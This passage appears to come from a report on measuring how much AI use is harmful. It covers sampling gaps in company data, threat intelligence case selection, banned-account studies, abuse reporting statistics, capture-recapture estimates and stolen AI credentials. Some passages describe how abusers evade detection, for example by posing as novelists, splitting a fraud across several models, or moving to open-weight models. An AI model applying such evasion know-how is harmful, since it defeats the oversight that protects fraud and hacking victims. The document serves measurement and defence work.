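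The highest rate in the table is about 150 times the lowest. The most common condition, severe vulnerability, can result from almost any serious misfortune. The rarest, a request that breaks the election rules, requires a user who is interested in elections, wants something the rules forbid and asks for it in a recognizable way. If Anthropic had counted every kind of policy violation in the same 250,000 conversations, the rate would have been at least as high as the rate for election violations alone.

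Adding the rates would produce a number with no clear meaning. The three rates for severe potential to distort a user's beliefs, values and actions sum to 0.14%, but one conversation can count toward all three, so the share of conversations with severe potential could be as low as 0.076%. Signs of actualized distortion come from conversations already counted as having moderate or severe potential. Percentages of users and of messages have different denominators, and no fixed factor converts one into the other.

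None of these rates covers fraud, hacking or help with weapons, so even a correct total would omit the crimes that people usually have in mind when they ask how much AI use is harmful. A provider could use the same methods to estimate how common these uses are, though disguised requests would make the results less reliable.

Outsiders can measure harm rates themselves using public collections of conversations such as WildChat, and can read every message to check a classifier's decisions. But Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) warns that public datasets lean toward casual use. The share of abusive or sexual messages in such a collection applies only to the people who contributed to it, and the share on a commercial service used by many programmers and office workers could be far lower. Fraudsters also have a reason not to contribute, so the same collection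 could overstate crude language and understate serious crime.

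## Whose use the samples leave out

The samples that companies draw from their own records also leave people out. A sample's coverage is the part of all AI use that it was drawn from. In most published studies, this is use from individual consumers' accounts, excluding several groups that the company removed before sampling.

### What the missing part could add

Divide all AI use into segments, such as consumer chats, business accounts and models that people run on their own computers. The overall harmful share is a weighted sum:

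overall share = w₁ × s₁ + w₂ × s₂ + w₃ × s₃ + …

Each w is a segment's fraction of all use, each s is that segment's own harmful share, and the weights add up to 1.

Suppose analysts can sample 80% of use and find that 0.01% of it is harmful, but nobody has examined the other 20%. If the unexamined part contains no harm, the overall share is 0.8 × 0.01%, or 0.008%. If 1% of it is harmful, the overall share is 0.008% + 0.2 × 1%, or about 0.21%. The true share could be anywhere between these two figures, and the higher is 26 times the lower.

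A larger sample of the observed part barely narrows the range for the overall share. With 100,000 conversations, ten of them harmful, chance error widens the range to 0.004% to 0.215%. With ten million, it is 0.0075% to 0.2085%. The analysts would learn far more from 3,000 random conversations in the missing part. If they found nothing harmful there, and could be sure of recognizing harm, the missing part's rate would probably be below 0.1% and the overall share below about 0.03%.

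The 1% ceiling is an assumption, and without it the overall harmful share could be as high as 20%. The weights are often guesses too, since nobody counts the conversations that people have with models on their own machines. Even if only 0.04% of the missing use were harmful, it would contain as much harmful use as everything the analysts can observe.

### What OpenAI removed from its ChatGPT sample

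*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), the working paper behind OpenAI's study of ChatGPT, describes its sample as "representative" in the abstract. Its main sample is a random selection of messages that people sent on the Free, Plus and Pro plans between May 2024 and June 2025, so it can represent only those plans. According to a summary by the United Nations University, the study also left out business and education accounts, people under 18 and people who used ChatGPT without logging in.

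OpenAI has since turned the study into a regular data series called Signals, which uses the same classifications. OpenAI's *Download data and methodology* gives a fuller list of exclusions for the data from July 2024 to December 2025.

| What Signals leaves out | Harmful use that could go with it |
|---|---|
| Banned and deactivated accounts | Abuse that OpenAI has already caught |
| Deleted conversations | Exchanges that the user wanted no record of |
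| Users who opted out of model training | Abuse by people who are careful with their data |
| Users who give their age as under 18 | Harm to children and teenagers |
| Enterprise messages | Misuse by employees, or by someone with an employee's login |

Removing banned accounts distorts a harm estimate more than any other exclusion. If OpenAI had banned 90% of abusive accounts before it drew the sample, the sample would contain a tenth of the abuse. Measuring that remainder is useful because it shows how much abuse enforcement has missed. But the remainder would shrink whenever enforcement improved, even if just as many people were trying to misuse the service.

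The exclusion can also create a false trend. Suppose abusers account for 0.1% of conversations every month, and every three months OpenAI bans half of those it hasn't yet caught. If it drew the whole sample at the end of 2025 and dropped every account banned by then, abusers' share of the sample would be nearly 0.1% for December 2025 but only about 0.006% for December 2024. Abuse would appear to have risen sixteenfold in a year because OpenAI had had longer to catch the earlier abusers.

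Leaving a few accounts out of a sample can greatly change the measured share of harmful use. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) examined about 6,000 heavy users with classifiers for signs of emotional involvement, such as calling the chatbot by a pet name. The classifiers rarely or never found such signs for most users, but for a few users they found them in more than half of conversations. Harmful use could be similarly concentrated. For example, in a sample of 1,000 accounts with 100 conversations each, ten accounts might have harmful use in half their conversations and the rest in 0.1%, for an overall rate of 0.6%. Leaving out five of those ten accounts would cut the rate to 0.35%.

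The effect of excluding people who opted out of training is harder to predict, because both a lawyer with confidential files and a careful fraudster might opt out. OpenAI doesn't state how many messages each exclusion removes, so outsiders also can't calculate what share of messages is missing.

Rules on training with user conversations also differ between companies and change over time. According to *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), OpenAI and Microsoft let users opt out, while Google and Meta did not offer a clear way to do so. Anthropic used conversations for training only if users opted in, until it announced in August 2025 that it would switch to an opt-out system. A study limited to conversations available for training would therefore have covered different groups of Claude users before and after the switch, and any change in the harmful share could come from the new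 people in the sample.

Chatterji and colleagues did not set out to estimate harm, so the near absence of crime from their topics is not evidence that crime is rare.

### Business customers and automated traffic

Business customers are missing from most published samples. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* explains that the company does not train on business customers' data, or on data from its programming interface (API), unless the customer opts in. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which now runs to September 2026, covers only plans that individuals manage. It also leaves out the programming tool Codex. This is a serious gap for counting computer crime, because most of the cyber offenders studied so far used a coding agent.

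An analyst can't fill the gap by assuming that business traffic resembles consumer chats. In a January 2026 report on the economic uses of Claude, Anthropic found that people collaborated with the model in just over half of Claude.ai conversations, for example by asking for feedback or refining a draft, while most traffic through its API was automated. Automated traffic could lower the harmful share if a company's software sent a million nearly identical invoices for sorting, or raise it if a spammer's software sent a million requests.

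The API also carries messages from people who never deal with the provider. *Tracking Conversations* (2026) lists 20 popular chatbot websites, including OpenRouter and Poe, which give their users access to models from several companies. Messages from these sites and from people using resold access are business traffic to the company that made the model. A consumer study could miss them even though individuals typed them.

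Seven of the 20 sites offer private or temporary chats, often with a promise not to keep the text. Like business contracts with zero data retention, these chats leave little or nothing for a later study to sample. A provider can still run a classifier during the conversation and keep only a count of the flags, but it can't go back to the text to check the classifier or answer a new question.

### Offenders who use another model

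No company can sample its competitors' conversations. Dataconomy reported one case in which OpenAI removed Chinese-language accounts that had used ChatGPT for malware and for phishing, which means tricking people into revealing passwords or other details. The same people had looked into automating their work with DeepSeek, a Chinese company's model. They did so before the ban, so the case shows that some offenders already have an alternative in mind, but not that bans drive them to other services.

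Users may not need a provider. DeepSeek and several other companies publish open-weight models, which anyone with suitable hardware can download and run. The developer never receives those conversations, so there is no central record to sample and no account to ban.

Here is what could happen if a provider banned a group of fraudsters and all of them carried on elsewhere.

| Where the conversations take place | Harmful conversations before the bans | After the bans |
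|---|---|---|
| Provider A, with 1 million conversations | 100 | 20 |
| Provider B, with 1 million conversations | 50 | 90 |
| Models that people run privately | 10 | 50 |
| Total | 160 | 160 |

Provider A could truthfully report that its harmful share had fallen by 80%, from 0.01% to 0.002%. Provider B's share would rise from 0.005% to 0.009%, and its critics might blame weak safeguards. Nobody would have the figures for the third row.

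This is the worst case for provider A. Some banned fraudsters would probably give up, and others would lose time or end up with a less capable model, so the bans could reduce the damage even if the number of harmful conversations stayed the same. But provider A's figures would be the same whether the 80 missing conversations had stopped or moved.

### How abusers' reactions distort a trend

Abusers who stay on a service also change how they use it. Suppose 1,000 people ask a model for a phishing email each month, and an update makes the model refuse. If most of them try two other wordings before giving up, the monthly count of harmful requests will rise toward 3,000 and then fall sharply. Neither the rise nor the fall would mean that the number of people who wanted to phish had changed.

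Someone who once asked for help with a whole fraud in one conversation might now ask one model for a list of small companies, another for a polite payment reminder and a third for a web page that takes card details. The count of harmful conversations then falls from one to zero, although the fraud still goes ahead. If the fraudster makes all three requests on one service and its staff connect them, the count could instead rise to three.

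Disguise has a similar effect. If abusers learn to pose as novelists or security instructors, and this cuts a classifier's sensitivity from 90% to 45%, the number of correct flags will halve. The provider could easily mistake this for a fall in abuse unless it measures the sensitivity again.

A trend can also come from new users. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) followed 11,905 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot chatbot between April and September 2024, and compared them with random samples of each day's conversations. In the daily samples, simple factual questions fell from 62% of tasks to 49%, while more complex research rose from 13% to 19%. Most of this shift came from new users, who behaved differently from earlier ones. Individual users hardly changed their habits, and the changes across the whole population were about three times as large as those within individuals.

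Hicke and Tomlinson's method would help explain a rise in the harmful share, though they did not study misuse. If existing users had started making more harmful requests, the provider might look for a change in its model that encouraged them. If newcomers were responsible, it might look at how they had signed up. To compare the two groups, the provider would have to keep the histories of accounts it later banned.

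### Conversations from outside the company's records

Researchers can avoid the company's exclusions by asking users for their conversations. In a paper with the same title as OpenAI's, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) analyzed 202,590 ChatGPT conversations from 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, who exported their histories and uploaded them for pay. This method can include people who opted out of training, whom Signals misses.

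The sample is still a poor place to look for crime. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026), which uses the same people, describes them as a convenience sample of workers on a crowdsourcing site who were willing to share their histories. Even if one ChatGPT user in 1,000 were a fraudster, and fraudsters were as willing to share as anyone else, there would be a 29% chance that a group of 1,252 included none. Donated histories are much better suited to studying harm to users, such as bad medical advice, because the people affected have less reason to hide it.

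WildChat is a public collection of conversations from people who received free chatbot access in exchange for permission to collect their chats. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), which analyzed 37,845 of these conversations, notes that the released non-toxic version of WildChat leaves out conversations flagged as toxic. A rate of abusive language calculated from that version would mainly measure what the filter missed.

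WildChat's users are unusual as well. Hicke and Tomlinson found that they resembled Bing Copilot's most active users more than its ordinary ones, and that many later conversations used identical templates for tasks such as translation and were probably sent by software.

### Outside researchers with a company's data

Anthropic tried another approach in 2026 by letting three outside groups design studies of Claude conversations from April and May, using the clustering tool Anthropic Insights. Each study covered about 250,000 conversations. Researchers at Stanford and Oxford studied conversations from Claude.ai, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, studied conversations from the programming tool Claude Code.

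The Stanford group asked what work people bring to Claude and how they divide it with the model. According to Anthropic (2026), the group found that users handed over consequential tasks, meaning work that affects other people or is hard to undo, in more than half of conversations. In nearly three quarters, the user set the direction and Claude assisted.

The Oxford group asked how people feel while they use Claude. In its early results, users were more positive when Claude was warm and pushed back when Claude refused or disagreed. These patterns don't establish which caused which, since friendly users may also draw warmer replies.

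METR estimated how much time coding agents save by comparing Claude's guesses of how long tasks would have taken without AI with how long they took with different Claude models. In its preliminary results, newer models save more time. The guesses correlated with real completion times in an earlier study of developers, but they could still be consistently too high.

None of the three groups set out to measure the harmful share. Some of their clusters described misuse, and Anthropic passed that information to its enforcement staff, but a cluster's size is not a reliable estimate of how common a harm is.

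Anthropic ran and paid for all the data collection. The researchers wrote the questions, and Anthropic's staff helped adapt them to the tool. The groups then tested the questions on WildChat, where they could read the conversations and check the answers. Some questions that had worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude's less casual traffic. OpenAI also used WildChat to compare its Signals classifiers with human judgments, so good results there may not carry over to ChatGPT either.

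The contract allowed Anthropic to review the work on four grounds: users' privacy, information that could help people break its rules, its own confidential information, and the accuracy of the research. The groups were free to publish findings that embarrassed the company. Anthropic's staff read the draft reports and asked for some corrections to how they described its method. The company also published the same aggregate data the researchers received, so others can dispute their interpretations.

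This arrangement deals with one weakness of companies' own studies, that a company may never ask an awkward question, but it does much less about whose use the samples cover. Anthropic left out all customers on its Team and Enterprise plans and everyone using its API. METR's sample was narrower because it came only from individual customers who had allowed Anthropic to use their data to improve its models. Anyone measuring harm would also need to know whether conversations from banned accounts stayed in any of the samples, which Anthropic doesn't state.

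The researchers also had to trust Anthropic's account of the data. Anthropic removed the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it strongly suspected that poor wording had produced misleading clusters. That may well have been the right decision, but the Oxford group couldn't check because it couldn't read the conversations. An outside privacy audit tested whether the results exposed any users, not whether they were accurate. Anthropic also chose all three partners from groups it already knew, which made sense for a trial but would be a weakness in permanent oversight.

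A future partner could ask about harm directly, using a multiple-choice question with a fixed definition. To learn much about Claude use as a whole, the partner would also need a say in which accounts and products the sample covered, and an independent party would have to check that Anthropic had drawn it as agreed. If several companies let the same researchers ask the same question before and after a wave of bans, they could detect some of the movement between services, though they would still miss anyone who had switched to a privately run model.

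## What threat intelligence reports can and cannot count

A random sample of conversations would probably miss a fraud gang with only 20 accounts, but a threat intelligence report can be about that gang alone. The number of cases a company publishes depends on how much misuse there is, but also on what investigators notice and what the company chooses to publish.

### From first signal to publication

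Investigators need a first signal, and Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) mentions two kinds, automated detection and user reports. A small lead can turn into a large case. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an investigation that began with some AI-generated social media posts and led to a supposed community of experts in Israel. The group's website was full of copied academic work and had an index of national "sovereignty" that flattered Russia. OpenAI banned the ChatGPT accounts from Russia that promoted the group.

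The next step is attribution, which means working out who controls the accounts. Outside evidence sometimes helps. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) connects a group of accounts with hackers whom two security firms had already described. In at least one case, someone had registered a ChatGPT account with an email address that reportedly also sent phishing messages. Otherwise investigators rely on clues such as the language of the prompts and when they were written. OpenAI concluded in *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) that one group of accounts probably served the interests of China's ruling party, but it could not establish which institution the users belonged to.

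Attribution also affects the count, because two operations may be counted as one if there is enough evidence to link them. An account on the social network X that posted one of this group's cartoons had also posted images from an operation that OpenAI described in October 2025. OpenAI considered this too little evidence to connect the two operations, so they remain separate cases.

A company's investigators mainly see what people type into that company's models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance scam whose operators' messages suggested that they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify either figure. In another case, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The user also asked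 ChatGPT to edit progress reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help. OpenAI's own records came from one ChatGPT account, while the reports described a wider effort with at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake social media accounts.

### Why the published number can mislead

An operation has to pass three steps before the public can read about it, so

published cases = true cases × chance of detection × chance of investigation × chance of publication.

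Each chance applies only to cases that passed the previous step. The invented figures below show what can happen when the chances differ between two kinds of misuse.

| | Scams | Espionage |
|---|---|---|
| True cases | 1,000 | 20 |
| Chance of detection | 20% | 50% |
| Chance that staff investigate a detected case | 10% | 100% |
| Chance that the company publishes an investigated case | 5% | 60% |
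| Published cases | 1 | 6 |

There are 50 scams for every espionage operation, but a reader of the published cases would find six espionage operations and one scam.

A provider is more likely to detect abuse when it improves its classifiers or receives more outside tips. It is less likely to detect abuse when abusers disguise their requests, when they do most of their work with another company's model, or when it keeps no text to search. The chance that the provider investigates depends on how many investigators it employs, how serious the case looks and how much evidence the accounts left.

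Publication is partly an editorial decision. A company may hold back a case to protect an ongoing inquiry or to avoid teaching others the method, and it may prefer cases that reflect well on its own work. It also has little reason to describe another scam that works the same way as earlier ones. OpenAI says it has taken down many scam operations, but its February 2026 report has case studies of only two. If companies favor new kinds of misuse, a case's chance of being published will tend to fall as its kind becomes common.

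A change in the number of published cases is therefore weak evidence of a trend. If the number of scams in the table halved to 500, but the company investigated 20% of those it detected and published 10% of those it investigated, it would publish two scam cases instead of one. Nobody can calculate the true number from the published cases without knowing the chances of detection, investigation and publication. A single published case represents 100 scam operations if one in 100 reaches publication, but 10,000 if one in 10,000 does.

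### Anthropic's September 2026 report

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They fall into seven areas: fraud, surveillance, cyber operations, influence operations (covert attempts to sway public opinion), biological misuse, conventional weapons development, and distillation (training a model on another model's answers to copy its abilities). Anthropic says that the cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel activity it had found.

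The space given to each area reflects that choice. In Anthropic's paginated version, influence operations take up 40 pages, cyber operations 37, and scams and fraud four. This does not mean that people use Claude for hacking nine times as often as for fraud.

Claims about "most" cases need the same caution. Anthropic found that in a majority of the cyber operations it describes, AI carried out or coordinated parts of the attack instead of just answering questions. But an attack that runs largely by itself is more notable than one in which somebody asks a chatbot to fix a script, so it may be more likely to be included. The majority could hold among all hackers who use Claude, or it could result entirely from how the cases were selected.

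The cases also differ greatly in size, but a tally by case would count each as one. One case is a suspected Russian espionage operation that targeted more than 20 organizations. Another covers several criminal groups that Anthropic suspects belong to the same hacking collective, though each group seems to have used its own tools and methods.

Apart from one case of distillation, none of the misuse involved Anthropic's more capable Fable and Mythos models. Anthropic points to the safeguards on these models, which may well be the main reason. But investigators would also find fewer cases if fewer people had access to these models, if people had access for less time, or if those who abuse them were better at hiding.

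### How OpenAI and Google choose and count

OpenAI publishes reports more often than Anthropic, with fewer cases in each. Its February 2026 report has seven case studies: four covert influence operations, two scams, and one set of accounts that gathered information about people in the United States. The June report has two influence operations, the August report has one, and *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October, has one from Russia and one from Iran. Nine of these twelve cases are influence operations, but the cases are not a random sample, so they don't show that three quarters of ChatGPT misuse is propaganda.

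OpenAI chose the two June cases for their subject matter. One group of accounts blamed data centers for rising electricity prices, and the other attacked American tariffs and technology policy. Most of the posts attracted little or no attention, and OpenAI says the cases matter because they show what Chinese operators are trying out. That is a fair reason to publish them. But OpenAI also had more reason than usual to choose these cases, because it has a commercial interest in data centers and accounts connected to the second group had spread false claims about the company.

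OpenAI normally counts networks or "clusters" of accounts, often without giving the number of accounts in each. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea* gives a total of more than 40 networks since February 2024. A case can involve one account, as with a user linked to Chinese law enforcement, or more than 15,000, as in a distillation campaign covered in The News International's *ChatGPT under attack?* (2026). The same people can also appear twice. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) includes an influence operation, probably Russian, that had returned after an earlier disruption.

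Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) covers misuse of other companies' AI tools as well as Gemini. This wider scope helps people who defend networks, since attackers don't limit themselves to one supplier, but it makes the report less useful for calculating a harmful share. Dividing Google's cases by the number of Gemini conversations would include misuse of other companies' tools in the numerator but leave conversations with those tools out of the denominator.

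Adding the three companies' cases together would be even worse, because an operation that used ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini could appear in all three companies' reports under different names and be counted three times.

### What a single case can show

One well-documented case is enough to prove that a kind of misuse exists, even if the case isn't typical. For example, the romance scam that OpenAI reported shows that criminals have combined a chatbot, which greeted targets, with staff who used ChatGPT to write and translate messages.

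Cases also show how misuse works and where defenders could interrupt it. OpenAI found that some AI-generated posts in an influence campaign received tens of thousands of views, while others from the same batch received almost none. OpenAI thinks the popularity of the accounts that posted them mattered more than the use of AI. In the romance scam, paid social media ads seem to have brought in many of the targets. In both cases, the social media company may be better able to limit the damage than the company that made the model.

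A series of reports can show how attackers' methods change. In November 2025, Anthropic described a suspected state-sponsored group that had used Claude to carry out much of a hacking campaign autonomously. By September 2026, Anthropic had found the same method among every class of attacker it investigated, including lone individuals. This is good evidence that the method has spread to new kinds of attackers, but it doesn't show how many of these attackers there are.

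### The study of 832 banned accounts

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), Guru, Moix and Klein analyzed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarized what each user had done and matched each summary to ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' techniques kept by the American non-profit MITRE. This produced 13,873 observations.

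According to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), 560 of the 832 accounts (67.3%) used AI to write malware. Only 54 (6.5%) used it for "lateral movement", or moving from one computer to another inside a victim's network. Guru and colleagues also found that 80% of the users had misused Claude Code.

The first figure does not mean that two thirds of all banned Claude accounts were making malware. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025 alone, so two thirds would be nearly a million malware writers in six months, whereas the study found 560 in a year.

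The headline is also unsupported if it refers to all accounts banned for hacking. Guru and colleagues selected the 832 accounts from a larger group because those accounts had enough detail to identify the techniques used. If the larger group had 10,000 accounts, the share that wrote malware could be anywhere from 5.6%, if only the 560 known accounts did, to 97%, if every unselected account did too. Narrowing this range would require evidence that the selected accounts resemble the others.

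Accounts with enough detail to study are probably not typical of all the accounts hackers use. Someone who spends weeks building malware leaves far more to analyze than someone who asks two questions and gives up. A coding tool may also leave a fuller record than a chat, because it keeps track of files and commands. Selecting accounts with enough detail could therefore have raised the 80% figure for Claude Code, even if many other hackers used the ordinary chatbot.

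### Whether attackers became more dangerous

Guru and colleagues gave every account a risk score from 0 to 100 that adds together the user's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm, and the actual or potential impact. Traditional formulas multiply such factors, so a zero on any one makes the total zero. They added them instead so that an account still gets a score when one factor is missing or unclear. For example, a beginner who accidentally produces working attack code can score well above zero without bad intent. A "medium risk" rating therefore means that a case deserves attention, whether or not an attack succeeded.

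The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues say better detection may have contributed, but they also saw more users asking for help with work inside a victim's network. Observations of one such technique, listing the accounts on a compromised system, rose by 8.9%, while those of phishing fell by 8.6%.

One possible explanation is that investigators recorded more about each account in the second half, which would have exposed more risky behavior. The median number of techniques per account was 16 in both halves, which is some evidence against this. The mix of accounts that investigators found could also have changed. If Anthropic's detection improved most for serious attackers, those attackers would make up more of the sample even if their share of all attackers stayed the same.

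Guru and colleagues also conclude that the number of people using AI for cyber operations is growing. The rise from 33% to 56% can't establish that, because it is a change in the share of accounts rated medium or higher, not in their number. For example, if the first half of the sample had 133 accounts rated medium or higher and 267 rated low, and the second half had 133 and 105, the share would rise from 33% to 56% while the number of accounts rated medium or higher stayed the same.

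Anthropic has used the study's findings to adjust its detection toward the techniques that go with high scores. This is sensible for security, but if the study were repeated next year, the banned accounts would probably have higher scores even if attackers had changed nothing.

### Total bans

Counts of all banned accounts are not limited to interesting cases, but they combine many kinds of violation. Anthropic's (2025) series of these counts begins with the second half of 2024.

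| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned on appeal | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

The stated grounds for a ban changed during this period. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) mentioned only its usage policy. By January 2026, Anthropic also listed its terms of service and its rules on supported countries. Anthropic may have enforced those rules all along, but the totals before and after the change may not measure the same thing.

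The share of appeals against bans that succeeded roughly tripled in the first half of 2026, which could mean that Anthropic was banning more people by mistake or that its reviewers had become more lenient. The 11% success rate doesn't apply to all 11.4 million bans, because the people who appeal are not a random sample of those banned. A programmer who has lost access to an important tool has much more reason to appeal than a spammer with 1,000 disposable accounts.

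EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026) reports a figure that does have a denominator, Anthropic's estimate that customers who violated its rules accounted for 5% to 7% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. This is far above the rates found in samples of conversations, partly because heavy users pay more and so make up a larger share of revenue. The estimate also counts revenue by customer, and much of what the customers who broke a rule did with Claude may have been harmless.

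### Reports to child-protection bodies

AI companies also publish how often they report suspected child sexual abuse material to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). NCMEC's CyberTipline has received such reports from the public and online services since 1998, according to its *2025 CyberTipline Report*. The first two rows below come from TechStory and the third from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*.

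| OpenAI, January–June | Reports | Pieces of content |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 947 | 3,252 |
| 2025 | 75,027 | 74,559 |
| 2026 | 126,597 | 126,226 |

Between 2024 and 2025, the number of reports rose 79-fold and the number of pieces of content rose 23-fold, so the number of pieces of content per report fell from more than three to about one. Neither column shows the number of offenders, because OpenAI may file several reports about the same user or image and includes follow-up reports in the total.

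Anthropic's numbers have risen steeply too. The company reported 613 pieces of content in the first half of 2025 and 5,005 in the second, then 15,079 reports in the first half of 2026. At first it relied on hash matching, which compares a digital fingerprint of each uploaded file with those of known abuse material. It later added classifiers that can recognize new material.

The classifiers account for only a small part of the increase. Anthropic attributes 12,614 of its reports from 2026 to hash matching and 2,018 to the classifier for new material. The hash-matching reports alone are about 20 times the 613 pieces of content from a year earlier, although one figure counts reports and the other counts pieces of content. The rest of the increase could come from more users, more abuse per user, a longer list of known files, or Anthropic using hash matching on more of its products.

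Very different changes can produce the same rise. In this invented example, each person found leads to one report.

| | Users | Abusers per million users | Share of abusers found | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 10 million | 100 | 40% | 400 |
| Second year, with more users | 20 million | 100 | 40% | 800 |
| Second year, with more abuse | 10 million | 200 | 40% | 800 |
| Second year, with better detection | 10 million | 100 | 80% | 800 |

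A company could distinguish between these explanations by publishing its number of active users and by running the old detection system alongside the new one for a while. If the old system's count stays flat while the new system's count doubles, better detection is the likely reason for the increase.

### Estimating how many accounts nobody found

A method called capture-recapture, which ecologists use to count animals, can estimate how much abuse a provider has missed. Suppose two detectors examine the same accounts over the same month. Detector A finds 400 abusive accounts, detector B finds 300, and 60 accounts are on both lists. B has therefore found 60 of A's 400, or 15%. If B also finds 15% of all abusive accounts, its 300 must be 15% of the total, which would be 2,000. As a formula,

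estimated total = (A's accounts × B's accounts) / accounts on both lists = (400 × 300) / 60 = 2,000.

The two detectors have found 640 different accounts between them, out of an estimated total of 2,000, so an estimated 1,360 are still active. Chance variation in the overlap gives a 95% interval of roughly 1,600 to 2,400 for the total.

The calculation assumes that an account on A's list is no more likely than any other abusive account to be on B's. But both detectors will tend to catch careless people who state their intentions openly. The same three numbers could arise if there were two kinds of abuser.

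| | Careless | Careful | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number of accounts | 200 | 6,000 | 6,200 |
| Accounts that A finds | 100 | 300 | 400 |
| Accounts that B finds | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| Accounts that both find | 50 | 10 | 60 |

The provider sees only the last three figures in the right-hand column and estimates 2,000 abusers, less than a third of the true number. Careless users are only 3% of abusers but make up 50 of the 60 accounts that appear on both lists. This overlap makes it seem that B catches 15% of all abusers, when it catches about 5%. The interval of 1,600 to 2,400 doesn't reflect this error because it allows only for chance.

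Applying the formula separately to careless and careful users would give the right answers, 200 and 6,000, but the provider would have to tell the two groups apart. The estimate would still leave out accounts that neither detector could catch.

Other mistakes make the estimate too high. Suppose 100 of A's accounts and 50 of B's are innocent, and none of these are on both lists. Removing them gives the correct estimate of 300 × 250 / 60, or 1,250. The estimate will also be too high if the provider bans A's accounts before B has examined them, because this shrinks the overlap regardless of how much abuse there is.

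Anthropic's child-safety figures come from two detection methods, but they can't be used in this formula. The classifier's count covers material that Anthropic identified by classification instead of by hash matching, so the published figures don't show how many files both methods would detect. To estimate the total, Anthropic would have to run the classifier on the known files found by hash matching and publish how many it recognized. Even then, the estimate would probably be too low if the classifier had been trained on similar images, because it would recognize known material more easily than new material.

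## Counting stolen, resold and fraudulent accounts

Counts of abusive accounts are easiest to interpret when each account belongs to one person and only that person uses it. But a thief may use someone else's account, a dozen strangers may share one, or a single company may run thousands.

### Four kinds of misused access

An intruder can take over a person's chatbot account or use a stolen API key, a string of characters that lets software use a model at the key owner's expense. A reseller can sell access against the provider's rules, and someone can register accounts in bulk under false identities.

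| What happens | Who is harmed | Do the prompts look harmful? |
|---|---|---|
| Account takeover | The owner, whose old chats the intruder can read | Sometimes, but the intruder may send no prompts at all |
| Use of a stolen API key | The owner, who gets the bill, and anyone the thief attacks | Depends on what the thief wants |
| Resale | The provider, and buyers whose chats the reseller keeps | Probably not in most cases |
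| Bulk registration | The provider, which loses free credits, and anyone the operator targets | Often not |

A stolen key can harm both its owner and other people. Okta, which sells login security, lists recent thefts of AI access that cost one organization nearly $1 million, a software architect $25,000 and an AI testing organization $600,000 in credits. Anthropic found that suspected members of a hacking collective had used one stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organizations, including a French retail chain.

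Resellers attract customers with discounts of 70% to 90%, according to Okta's *Free tokens for sale*. Some buyers also want anonymity or live where the provider doesn't offer its service. Some resellers save their customers' conversations and sell them to AI developers.

The four kinds overlap. Anthropic describes services that open thousands of accounts with false identities and stolen cards, add stolen API keys, and sell the access. One such service could appear in three counts, so adding the counts would inflate the total.

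### Logins found in stolen data

People outside an AI company can't see who logs in, but they can examine the data that criminals trade. Much of it comes from infostealers, malware that copies saved passwords and other login data from infected computers. Security firms collect the resulting logs and search them for the names of AI services.

VPNOverview and ZeroSecurity reported two early counts by the Singapore firm Group-IB. IT Brew (2026) reports an IBM figure for 2025, and SOCRadar's *The AI Agent Credential Crisis* (2026) gives a figure for the same year that is about ten times as large.

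| Who counted | Period | What they counted | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group-IB | June 2022 to May 2023 | Infected devices with a saved ChatGPT login | 101,134 |
| Group-IB | January to October 2023 | OpenAI credentials for sale | About 225,000 |
| IBM | 2025 | ChatGPT credentials taken by infostealers | 300,000 |
| SOCRadar | 2025 | Credential records tied to OpenAI | Over 3.1 million |

These figures don't form a trend, because the first two periods overlap by five months and the units differ. Group-IB counted infected devices, but TechRadar's headline, *Over 100,000 ChatGPT accounts stolen and sold on dark web*, described them as stolen accounts. OpenAI responded that nobody had breached its own systems, as reported in TechRadar's *OpenAI says it's your fault your ChatGPT account got breached*.

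IBM's and SOCRadar's counts may differ partly because some logins were counted more than once. KELA, another security firm, explains that criminals sell stolen logins in bulk, one at a time and by subscription, and sometimes share them for free, so the same login can turn up in many places. IBM and SOCRadar may also have searched different collections of logs. Their counts are equivalent to about 0.04% and 0.4% of the 800 million weekly users that ChatGPT reportedly had, but neither figure is the share of accounts that someone abused.

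Okta published a smaller but more detailed count, based on logs from 5,871 infected machines in 162 countries. Someone had released the logs for free on the messaging service Telegram on 2 August 2026. Okta searched them for session tokens, which browsers store so that people stay logged in. It found 561 tokens for Anthropic on 404 of the machines, but only 164 of the tokens (29%) had not yet expired. It also found 24 working API keys for four AI services.

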